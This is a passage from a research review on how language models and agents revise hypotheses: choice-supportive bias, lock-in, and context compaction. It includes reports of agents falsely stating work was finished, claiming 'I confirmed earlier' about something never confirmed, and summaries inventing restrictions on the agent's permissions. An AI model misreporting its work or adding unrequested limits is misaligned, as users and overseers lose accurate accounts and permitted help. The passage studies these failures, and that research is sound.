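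Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models they tested have a choice-supportive bias, meaning that choosing an option makes them more confident in it. They found no confirmation bias in how the models weighed advice, since the models gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice. But a choice-supportive bias can still make an agent stick with its first hypothesis, and someone who saw only the final answers might mistake this for confirmation bias.

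They also tested three explanations. One was that the model copies the visible letter, in which case it would copy a wrong one too. To check this, they gave the model an easy task, choosing which of two numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own.

Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the model could look up everything it needed. The bias remained even with this evidence in view. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when that answer was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

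The source of the first answer mattered. When the prompt attributed it to another model, the rate of changes was about the same whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). That prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, so the attribution was not the only difference. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that just any early answer would have had the same effect.

The bias also appeared in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. o1-preview changed its initial answer in 42.6% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 18.1% when it was visible, so reasoning before answering did not remove the effect in that model.

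### How remembering a choice can cause the bias

The theory of limited memory suggests that an agent relies on first impressions because it has lost evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a bias that appears when the model's own answer stays in its record. The model was more likely to change its answer when the record left that answer out.

Maechler and colleagues' noisy networks also relied on an earlier choice, but this was reasonable because noise had erased much of the evidence behind it. Gemma still had access to everything it had used for its first answer. That answer added no information about the city, so nothing justified the extra 21 points of confidence.

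An agent that keeps its full history in view may have stated its hypothesis dozens of times in plans, comments and messages to the user. If each statement has the same effect as Gemma's visible answer, a larger context window could make the agent harder to persuade. Removing the old statements while keeping the evidence should then weaken the bias, and a summary that keeps the conclusion but drops the evidence should preserve it.

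There are two reasons for caution about applying the result to agents. First, an agent's conclusion may rest on fifty steps of work that it cannot easily repeat, so it is sensible for the agent to give its own record some weight, whereas Gemma's first answer took no work. Second, hiding that answer made Gemma far too responsive to opposing advice. After such advice, its confidence was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

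Keeping a model's earlier answers in view can improve its judgement, because its tendency to agree with itself makes its beliefs more consistent, though this does not make them true. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events. In separate conversations, models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule, for example by giving an event and its opposite probabilities that did not add up to 100%. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

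The same pull may explain part of the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured. They asked models about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum and whether a conference would accept a paper. They treated the opinion at the start of a model's output as its starting belief and the opinion at the end as its final one, so the model had its first opinion in view as it reasoned. Where the right answer was known, stronger entrenchment was associated with less accurate final beliefs. They did not hide the first opinion in any test, so they could not tell whether seeing it caused the entrenchment.

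### Evidence that counts for less as a game goes on

Most of these tests involve only a few observations or a single piece of advice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tracked a model's beliefs during games in which it must work out something hidden about the other players. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose action A or B, and the opponent is one of two types with different habits. The prompt contains the complete history and is short even at the end of the game.

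If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12. Sobotka and colleagues compared this correct change with the change in the model's internal belief in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They define "internal belief" as what a probe, a simple statistical model trained on the language model's internal activity, can infer about the opponent.

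The correlation between actual and correct changes in belief, calculated across many games, fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game, and by turn 3 in a version of poker and in a game about finding a hidden player. The changes also shrank. Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount in early rounds of the simple game but by too little in later ones. As a result, early evidence influences the final belief more than late evidence does, even though the model can still see all of it.

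In round 15, a probe trained on Llama's internal activity quickly learned to read the opponent's first and latest actions, but it needed more training to read the actions in between. This suggests that a model can favour both the start and the end of a long record, which a memory weight that favours only early or only recent evidence cannot describe.

A probe may read confident states poorly, which would make late changes look too small. However, the models' stated beliefs also agreed less with Bayes' rule over time. A more serious limitation is that the models often did not act on the beliefs the probe could read. In about 95% of the simple games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to its internal belief. An agent that keeps following an old plan may therefore have registered the contrary evidence without using it.

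*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures stated beliefs and behaviour separately. A stated belief is the model's answer to a question about what it believes, and behaviour is which of the available actions the model chooses, using tool calls as an agent would. A belief shift is a change in either one between an empty context and a context full of earlier material. This material can come from another agent trying to persuade the model or from the model's own reading and research. A shift is not necessarily a mistake, because the material may be relevant evidence.

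### Why the results differ

Differences in how much the models reasoned explain much of the disagreement between studies. Filbry et al., Igoe et al. and Guiomar et al. each tested the same models with more and less reasoning, and in all three studies more reasoning brought the models closer to correct updating. Lei and Cooper's models had to answer immediately, and Sobotka et al.'s prompt for the simple game asked for a single letter. These results show what models do without written calculation, but most current agents don't work that way.

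How well a model weighs evidence also depends on the task. ProteinWorld supplies every probability, so a model that can do the arithmetic gets the right answer. Igoe and colleagues' models had to judge the strength of each result themselves. The order of the results hardly affected them, so they showed little first-impression bias, but even the strongest models changed their estimates too much in response to the results.

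The newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show little or no preference for early evidence, while much of the evidence for stubbornness comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. No study here isolated the effect of model age, so newer models may be better because of their training, their size or the amount of reasoning they do.

A visible earlier answer may influence a model even if the model is newer or uses reasoning. The ProteinWorld prompts that Filbry and colleagues describe contain the prior and the results, but not the model's previous conclusions. Igoe and colleagues' position test likewise contains only evidence. The models that He and colleagues tested did reason, but they began with their own opinion and became more entrenched in it. An agent on a long task is in a similar position because its record contains its own hypotheses and it must judge the strength of most results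 itself.

A direct test would add one line to ProteinWorld stating the probabilities the model gave after the first two results. Some runs would show the line, others would hide it, and the rest would attribute it to another model. If a current reasoning model still calculates the correct belief in all three cases, Kumaran and colleagues' effect probably depends on quick answers or older models. If it does so only when the line is hidden, comparisons of memory designs must vary an agent's memory of the evidence separately from its memory of its own conclusions.

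## Do agents on long tasks revise their first hypothesis when evidence turns against it?

An agent must choose tests that could prove its hypothesis wrong, work out what each result implies, and revise the hypothesis if necessary, while a model that receives all the evidence at once only has to weigh it. Agents often end up with a wrong hypothesis even when the whole record is still in context. In the study that traces this failure most closely, agents usually obtained the evidence they needed but did not work out which hypothesis it supported.

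### How often agents change their minds

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, required the agent to follow a known procedure. In others it had to discover something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule or the ions in a solution. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

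The researchers sampled runs in which the agent wrote out its thoughts before each action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and linked steps that depended on each other. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns. The agent ignored evidence it had collected in 68% of runs and never updated a belief in 71%. Contrary evidence led it to a new hypothesis in only 26% of runs.

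These figures suggest widespread lock-in, but they are hard to interpret. A run counts as ignoring evidence if even one result goes unused. An agent that used each result with 95% probability would still leave at least one of 20 results unused in 64% of runs. The rates for individual models show the problem:

| Model | Left some evidence unused | Revised after a refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
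|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude left evidence unused most often, yet it also revised its hypotheses most often. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results to leave unused. (A sentence in the paper's appendix gives quite different rates for Claude and GPT-4o, but only the rates in this table are consistent with the overall figures.)

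The 26% figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the first hypothesis was right or nothing contradicted it. The last column is closer to a measure of lock-in, and its rates are much lower than 68%.

The labelling may also exaggerate how much evidence agents ignored. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a result with no link to a later step counts as unused. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked, but they don't appear to have checked for links Claude missed.

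Some runs show lock-in clearly. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, a set of signals that shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It proposed a structure, simulated the spectrum, and found six hydrogens where the measurement showed three. It wrote that the structure was wrong. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same structure.

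Forgetting cannot explain that answer, since the agent discussed the mismatch when it submitted. Ríos-García and colleagues' agents generally kept their full history, and each task allowed only 20 to 40 model calls. If the history outgrew the context window, the harness cut older tool results to 100 characters but left the agent's own statements intact. Any such run would have lost evidence but kept the conclusions drawn from it.

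A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of harness accounted for 1.5%. But neither harness summarised the history, so the comparison does not measure how much the design of an agent's memory matters.

### Connecting a result to a hypothesis

To find out where an agent's reasoning fails, researchers need to know the right answer and which results should have led to it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, used artificial organisms for this purpose. Each organism has 20 genes, with invented names, that influence one another and control three traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes the organism ill. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, changing genes or external signals and measuring the traits. It then submits a single diagnosis, which it cannot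 change, and tries to restore the healthy traits.

Seven models each investigated 60 organisms. The researchers could simulate every fault and every experiment, so they knew which results would distinguish the true fault from a rival that caused the same initial symptoms. For 43 organisms, there was at least one such rival that an available experiment could rule out. Agents obtained a distinguishing result in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first obtaining such a result, so it came early enough for them to use.

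Gogleva and colleagues then turned one real session for each of the 43 organisms into a plain log of experiments and results. They gave the same logs to all seven models, with different amounts of help:

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The full log, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 88–100% |
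| The full log and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full log only | 37–77% |
| Its own live investigation | 9–58% |

The models could find and interpret a decisive result in a full log if they knew what result to expect from each fault. When they had to work that out themselves, some did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. In the earlier debugging example, an agent with this problem would see the error return on a fresh machine but not realise that a corrupted cache should not cause an error there, so the result counts against the cache hypothesis. Protocols that force explicit belief revision try to get agents to make this inference.

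Neither forgetting nor attachment to a first idea can explain these errors. The logs were only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long, so every result was in the models' context, and the models had no earlier hypothesis of their own when they read the logs.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 test attachment more directly, because 42 of the 43 logs came from its own sessions. The model diagnosed 58% of these organisms correctly both in its live investigations and when it read the logs without any of its earlier reasoning. If its earlier statements had been holding it back, removing them should have raised its accuracy. With 43 organisms, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

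In another test, the researchers told each model which of two faults was its current hypothesis, then showed it a decisive result against that hypothesis. Six of the seven models revised the hypothesis every time, and the seventh did so in 94% of cases. The models were more prone to the opposite mistake, switching hypotheses in 5 to 13 of 43 cases when a result fitted both faults about equally well.

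An agent may be less likely to give up a hypothesis it has developed over twenty experiments than one assigned to it in a single line. Kumaran and colleagues found that models changed their answers less often when they could see their own first answer. Tests with assigned hypotheses therefore show that models can revise, but not that they will revise partway through a long investigation.

### Choosing tests that could refute a guess

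Agents can also keep a wrong hypothesis because they never run a test that would refute it. In the organism task, 24.1% of the experiments that agents chose before giving a diagnosis could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. Running more experiments did not help. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer.

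The agents' choice of experiments mattered more. When an agent had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene, it made the right diagnosis in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when it had tried only one direction. Comparing the two effects may make the cause easier to see. But an agent that already suspects the right gene may also test it more thoroughly, in which case the testing is a result of being on the right track.

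Better evidence seems to help some models a great deal. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the 43 organisms when it investigated them itself and 37% when it read the shared logs, which came almost entirely from Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already tested every gene, improved only from 44% to 47%. The weaker investigators therefore probably did worse partly because they chose poor tests, although reading a log also freed them from their own earlier conclusions.

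Jhaveri and colleagues used a number puzzle to look more closely at how models choose tests. Each game starts from a triple such as 12, −36, −36 and runs for 45 rounds, each with one guess and one test. Suppose the rule is "all numbers are even" and the model guesses "the second and third numbers are equal". If it tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, which both fit its guess, it gets two yeses and learns little. Testing 2, 4, 6, which doesn't fit its guess, would also get a yes and immediately refute the guess.

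All earlier guesses, tests and answers, each about a line long, stayed in the conversation. The harness removed only the reasoning that a model wrote before each reply. A model that kept a refuted guess therefore still had the result that refuted it in its context, though it may have lost its own explanation of why that result mattered.

The researchers tried two prompts adapted from experiments on people. One tells the model to pick a feature of an example triple and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. The other asks it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that do not. The table shows the average share of puzzles solved:

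| Prompt | Six models with reasoning | Five models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Test opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% |

The reported improvement from 42% to 56% is the average effect of the two prompts on models that reason before answering. Without reasoning, the second prompt made the models worse on average.

The prompts usually raised the share of incompatible tests, and models that ran more of these tended to solve more puzzles. But success sometimes rose without an increase in incompatible tests. With the opposites prompt, QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% solved while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests barely changed. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from one incompatible test for every two compatible ones to one for every seven. Some of the benefit must therefore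 come from something else, such as making better use of the answers.

Training can make this habit last without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced under the opposites prompt, then gave it competition mathematics problems and up to five retries after a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model solved 60% of one set, while the original solved 33%. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures include problems solved at the first attempt, so some of the gain may not come from better revision.

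### Settling early without rejecting evidence

An agent can settle on a course of action before any evidence has turned against it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it could answer by searching documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's internal activity as a list of 8,192 numbers. They measured how far the runs on the same question had converged by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

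When a question's runs had more similar activity, the number of steps varied less between them, with a correlation of −0.35. But much of this link comes from the documents the agents retrieved, because agents that read similar text have similar activity and behave alike. The correlation disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for how much the text overlapped. On the harder questions, there was no correlation even before this adjustment.

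The measure tracks consistency, so it cannot distinguish an agent that quickly finds the right answer from one that quickly settles on a wrong one. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta acknowledge this limitation, and also that they did not observe the agent rejecting a correction in any run. The agent could see its earlier steps throughout, so forgetting is not needed to explain the repeated wrong answers.

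The researchers also told the agent to commit to a strategy after its third step. This reduced variation between runs by 28% compared with adding neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text, so the instruction had no measurable effect on accuracy on these questions.

Early commitment did more damage in the planning tasks of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their agents answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The agent's position, the available moves and where they led were all explicit, as was a score for each move. The researchers set up traps, which are moves that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. They compared several ways of choosing a move:

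| Method | Fell for a trap on the first move | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best-looking next move | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep several promising paths | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look a few moves ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' method | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE simulates many possible futures, uses their outcomes to re-evaluate the first move, and plans again after every step. Keeping several paths open did not prevent early mistakes, because the agent still ranked the paths by how good their first moves looked.

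An agent that looks only at the next score can fall for a trap on its first move. If move A scores 2 and leads nowhere, while move B scores 1 and leads to the answer, the agent will choose A. Forgetting can't explain this mistake, because the agent has no history yet. Nor is it confirmation bias, because the agent can make it without holding any hypothesis. The low recovery rates are also partly due to the task. When Wang and colleagues forced agents to start with a trap, every method failed, including those that looked ahead.

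A wrong start could still become harder to abandon as an agent builds on it. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this by starting new runs with most of the steps from an earlier failed run, including its reasoning, already in the history. The harness repeated the tool calls, so the new agent could also see their results. When the history contained all but the last one or two steps, success fell to 12% or less for identifying molecules and for identifying ions, but stayed at 40% or more for a task that involved building a machine-learning model.

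The researchers conclude that faulty reasoning strongly anchors the agent. This is the best evidence in these studies that an agent's own record can keep it committed to a mistake. In the ion task, however, another possible explanation is that repeating the earlier tests uses up the limited sample, leaving the new agent less for better tests. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that Opus did no better without its earlier reasoning, but Opus's reasoning was a mix of good and bad, whereas every history here came from a failed run. Giving new agents the failed run's test results without its reasoning would show whether the results or the reasoning causes the harm.

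### Little reason to reopen the question

Agents may also keep a wrong hypothesis because they gain nothing by checking it. In the organism task, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored the health of all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. Changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so an agent scored only on the organism's health would get full marks even with the wrong explanation. Similarly, a coding agent whose workaround makes all the tests pass has little reason to check its diagnosis of the bug.

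The rules of a task can also make revision impossible. One agent in the organism study tested a gene called G008 three times, and each result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, it still diagnosed G008 as the fault. None of its single-gene or single-signal experiments before the diagnosis met the researchers' threshold for decisive evidence. A later experiment did, but by then the agent could not change its answer.

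An agent's submitted answer may not match its stated conclusions. The agent that identified a molecule from its spectrum had to name some structure. If a doubtful answer scores no worse than none, it can be reasonable to submit a structure the agent has already called wrong. Readers cannot tell such a guess from lock-in by looking at the final answer alone.

But a reward for finishing cannot explain everything. The number puzzle ran for 45 rounds whatever the model guessed, so avoiding difficult tests could not end it sooner, yet most models still ran far more compatible tests than incompatible ones. In the organism task, GPT-4o used only 28% of its experiment budget, possibly from lack of effort, but Opus used 84% and still misdiagnosed nearly half of the organisms.

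None of these studies varied the rewards, so the influence of incentives is unknown. The organism task would be a good way to measure it. One group of agents would score points only for restoring health and another only for the right diagnosis, with both free to change their diagnosis until the end. If the second group revised wrong diagnoses much more often, incentives would explain part of the failure. If both groups did equally badly, the more likely cause would be that agents struggle to work out what effects each fault would have.

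## What happens to a hypothesis when the history is replaced by a summary?

Most of the agents described so far still had access to their own record. Compaction replaces that record with a summary, which becomes the agent's only source for its earlier hypothesis. Besides lock-in and decision loss, compaction can cause fresh invention, in which the summarizing model adds a claim or plan that nothing in the history supports. Studies of ordinary summaries have found much fresh invention and very little clear lock-in.

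### One false claim through repeated rewriting

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two false claims through one agent's memory. After every action, a small language model wrote a new memory of at most 150 tokens from the old memory, the action and the new observation. At one step, the old memory placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, but the new observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The new memory gave the correct room but still described the pot as holding the substance.

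The claim about the pot lasted through further rewrites, although the observations kept showing an empty pot. Its wording eventually became ambiguous, and then the claim disappeared without being corrected. The error about the room came back after the model had corrected it.

This is lock-in in the strict sense, because the model had both the claim and the observation that refuted it in the same short input. Lack of space is a poor explanation, since "the pot is empty" is no longer than the false claim. But Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, and the model was tiny by current standards, so the example shows only that such lock-in can happen.

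A stronger model can also carry a false belief in its notes for a long time. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. Every hour the harness cleared the context and reset the island, so an agent kept only the files it had written. One agent's files contained the false claim that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them. The researchers later asked copies of this agent to build the tallest tower they could in an hour. Copies built significantly taller towers when every mention of the claim had been erased from their notes. Only the notes differed, so the false belief had made the other towers shorter.

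That agent may never have rejected any evidence, because an agent that thinks placing blocks doesn't work has little reason to try it. Another agent had recorded as fact that it could not place the island's rock. It happened to try again from a greater height, succeeded, and dropped the belief.

### What models write in summaries

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined where the statements in summaries come from. On 8 October 2026 they collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 include instructions to report decisions or next steps, with 18 covering the decisions made so far and 17 the remaining work. A model that answers such a prompt must work out again where the task stands and what to do next.

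They then ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps for everyday errands. The same model wrote the summaries, using the compaction prompt from the open-source harness OpenClaw. This produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A judge model called Jev, which outputs a probability instead of text, checked whether each entry contained information from the environment's outputs or from the previous summary.

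| Part of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The two highest figures look worse than they are. The user's instruction does not count as a source because it stays in the agent's view after compaction, but OpenClaw puts it at the top of the pending requests in every summary. That would account for about half of the entries in that section. A plan such as "send the report next" also has no source in any tool output, but it may still be a good plan.

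Jev also misses many sources. Min and Chen had other language models annotate 150 decisions and 150 open tasks, and Jev recognised only 64.2% of the entries that the annotators considered supported. The published rates imply that Jev found no source for nearly half of this sample, while the annotators found none for about 18%. Even if that 18% were all open tasks, they would be little more than a third of the open tasks sampled. The 67.7% is therefore a loose upper bound, and Min and Chen describe their figures as upper bounds.

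*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Some stored memories were not supported by their citations, but a search of the wider history found support for nearly 60% of these.

Invented rules about what an agent may do appear to be rare in summaries. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents tasks with a known list of permissions and checked their summaries against it. Two AI readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries from two open models, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. They read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some. Chu also replaced the invented restrictions with neutral text and reran the agent that received the summary. The planned test found no significant change in the agent's behaviour, and a follow-up test found only a fragile one.

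### New guesses in place of old ones

Min and Chen found little simple lock-in, where an early guess passes from one summary to the next. Of the decisions and open tasks that had no source, only 20.5% reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Entries with a source disappeared almost as quickly, with 22.6% reappearing in the next summary.

Yet the average number of unsupported decisions and open tasks hardly changed, because the summarising model added new ones about as fast as it dropped old ones. The average was 4.3 in an agent's first summary, 3.9 in its second and 3.8 in later ones. If about a fifth of the first 4.3 carried over, roughly three of the 3.9 in the second summary were new.

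Min and Chen counted an entry as carried over only if the wording was nearly identical, so high turnover is good evidence that the wording changes between summaries but weaker evidence that the ideas are lost. If one summary contained "suspect the cache" and the next "stale cached data is the likely cause", their method would record one guess as lost and another as new. Open tasks should also disappear as the agent completes them, so high turnover is partly a sign of progress.

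The previous summary also counts as a source, so a guess that was unsupported in one summary can look supported when the next summary repeats it. Fryer and colleagues' learner makes a similar mistake when it counts its own guesses as evidence. In Min and Chen's data, the unsupported share of decisions and open tasks fell from 54.9% at the first compaction to 29.6% from the third onwards. Some of that fall may come from old guesses being counted as supported.

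### From a summary entry to a failed task

Min and Chen traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. They set aside nine of the 44 failures because the benchmark's own solutions to those tasks were faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. The environment's outputs supported four of these entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

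In 15 runs the summary changed the meaning of the user's instruction. One user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. In five runs the summary called for output that the user had not requested. After one refund, for example, the agent reported a transaction number, and the benchmark marked the task as failed. In three runs the agent relied on false information in the summary, such as a wrong payment total.

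In the last six runs, the summary either kept one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. Only these runs resemble lock-in, and Min and Chen do not report whether the agent had received evidence against its choice.

The count of 29 out of 35 does not show that summaries caused 29 failures. An agent working from a summary will also carry out its entries in successful runs, and Min and Chen give no comparable count for those. In the annotated sample, following an unsupported entry would have been correct 90.6% of the time, and following a supported one 92.2%. Many of the failures might also have happened without compaction. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the same model failed 23.2% of runs with ordinary summaries and 15.9% with its full history. In addition, nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task.

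### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes unsupported entries before the agent reads the summary. A model first writes the summary as usual. A search then finds the passages in the environment's outputs that best match each entry. Jev reads these passages, the previous summary and all the entries together, and estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a source. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. This process repeats at every compaction, with the pruned summary used as the previous summary in the next one, so a deleted guess cannot serve as a source later.

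They tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs, a measure of reliability.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
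| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Pruning raised reliability by between 2.1 percentage points (two tasks out of 95) and 8.9 points (15 out of 168). The smallest gain could easily be chance, and it came with a one-point drop in average accuracy. The judge costs less than a fifth of a cent per task, and the shorter summaries slightly reduce the agent's token use.

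Deleting entries from the summary helps even though most of them are correct, and one example suggests why. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent failed in two of three runs because it deleted the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no". With the entry removed, the agent went back to the original instruction and succeeded every time. Deleting an unsupported reading of the task does little harm when the agent can still see the task itself. In a long conversation where the agent can no longer see the user's earlier messages, the same deletion could remove the only record of what the user wanted.

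Shorter summaries alone do not explain the gain. When the summarising model judged its own entries, it deleted a similar share of them, but reliability fell below that of ordinary summaries in three of the four settings. Unsupported entries also explain only part of the gain. Min and Chen examined ten AppWorld tasks that the agent always solved with pruning and failed at least twice without it, and traced the failure to an unsupported entry in only four.

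Source-Judged Compaction targets newly invented claims and was not designed to correct mistaken inferences from real evidence, so it would not stop an agent from keeping a wrong hypothesis that cites a real observation. For example, "The error vanished when I cleared the cache, so the cache is at fault" would stay in the summary because it contains a real result, even if a later test had refuted the conclusion.

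### A correct decision lost in compaction

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the Pi session in which the agent had lost its decision to use a hook in Pi's copying code, and compared three compaction methods.

In Pi's default method, the model writes a summary under fixed headings, without access to the agent's earlier reasoning. The extension pi-vcc, which the original session used, makes a digest by fixed rules and keeps the agent's words only from the most recent stretch. The researchers' method, transparent-compact-pi or TC, also uses fixed rules, but keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text in order. It explains to the agent what is missing and provides a tool to search the full record, including the reasoning. The researchers also tested one version of TC without the explanations and another without access to the reasoning.

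| Method | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC without the explanations | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

Woolford and Suzuki registered their hypotheses in advance, and the models scored the runs without information about which method each run had used. TC did significantly better than both alternatives. Removing its explanations made no significant difference, though the test could have detected only a large one.

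A single compaction can both lose a decision and add a claim the agent never made. The default summaries left out the decision, and 26 of the 35 also stated flatly that an extension could not reach the copying code, although the agent had worked out that it could. Some agents then mistook the summarising model's conclusion for their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed.

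It is unclear how much harm the false statements did. With the original model, Qwen3.8-27B, they had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overturned them within a few dozen steps. GPT-6.1 Terra did much worse. All 20 of its default summaries described the investigation as finished, and none of those runs kept the decision. With TC and no access to earlier reasoning, the model kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs.

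TC without access to earlier reasoning still did well because the agent's visible text contained traces of the plan. Just after first considering the hook, the agent had written that it would check how an extension connects to the running interface. The agent kept the decision in 21 of the 28 runs that later quoted or paraphrased this sentence, compared with 19 of the other 42.

Agents' expectations may also have affected how they read the same code. Across all the compacted Qwen runs, agents that had mentioned the hook before rereading the copying code kept the decision in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for those that had not. The researchers did not assign agents to these groups, so more capable runs may simply have been more likely both to mention the hook and to keep the decision. If the expectation did affect the reading, it helped only because the plan was right, and with a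 wrong plan the same tendency would be confirmation bias.

A few runs did show lock-in on the invented claim. The hook would replace an object's copying function, and five agents with default summaries found that Pi gives extensions that object. They still said there was no hook.

All of this evidence comes from one session, which the researchers chose because compaction had gone wrong in it. They report finding only a handful of similar cases, all less clear. They also designed the compaction method that performed best. The scoring rewards keeping the old direction, which was sound in this session. A method that preserves an agent's earlier words might preserve a wrong plan equally well, and this experiment cannot test that.

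### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, usually as general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model keeps revising such notes. They took 19 coloured-grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then worked through the puzzles repeatedly, rewriting its notes after each one with the correct solution available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle.

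The experience was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting made the results worse. A larger test on 33 puzzles gave a similar result. Average accuracy was 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten, compared with 58.5% without notes.

In an experiment more directly relevant to early hypotheses, a model that could add notes but not edit old ones reached 50.0% accuracy when it could see its old notes and 70.0% when it could not. Seeing the old notes made its new ones worse, as would be expected if early mistakes anchor later notes. When the model could also edit the old notes, its accuracy was 43.2%. When it was given the raw solved examples and no notes, its accuracy was 76.6%.

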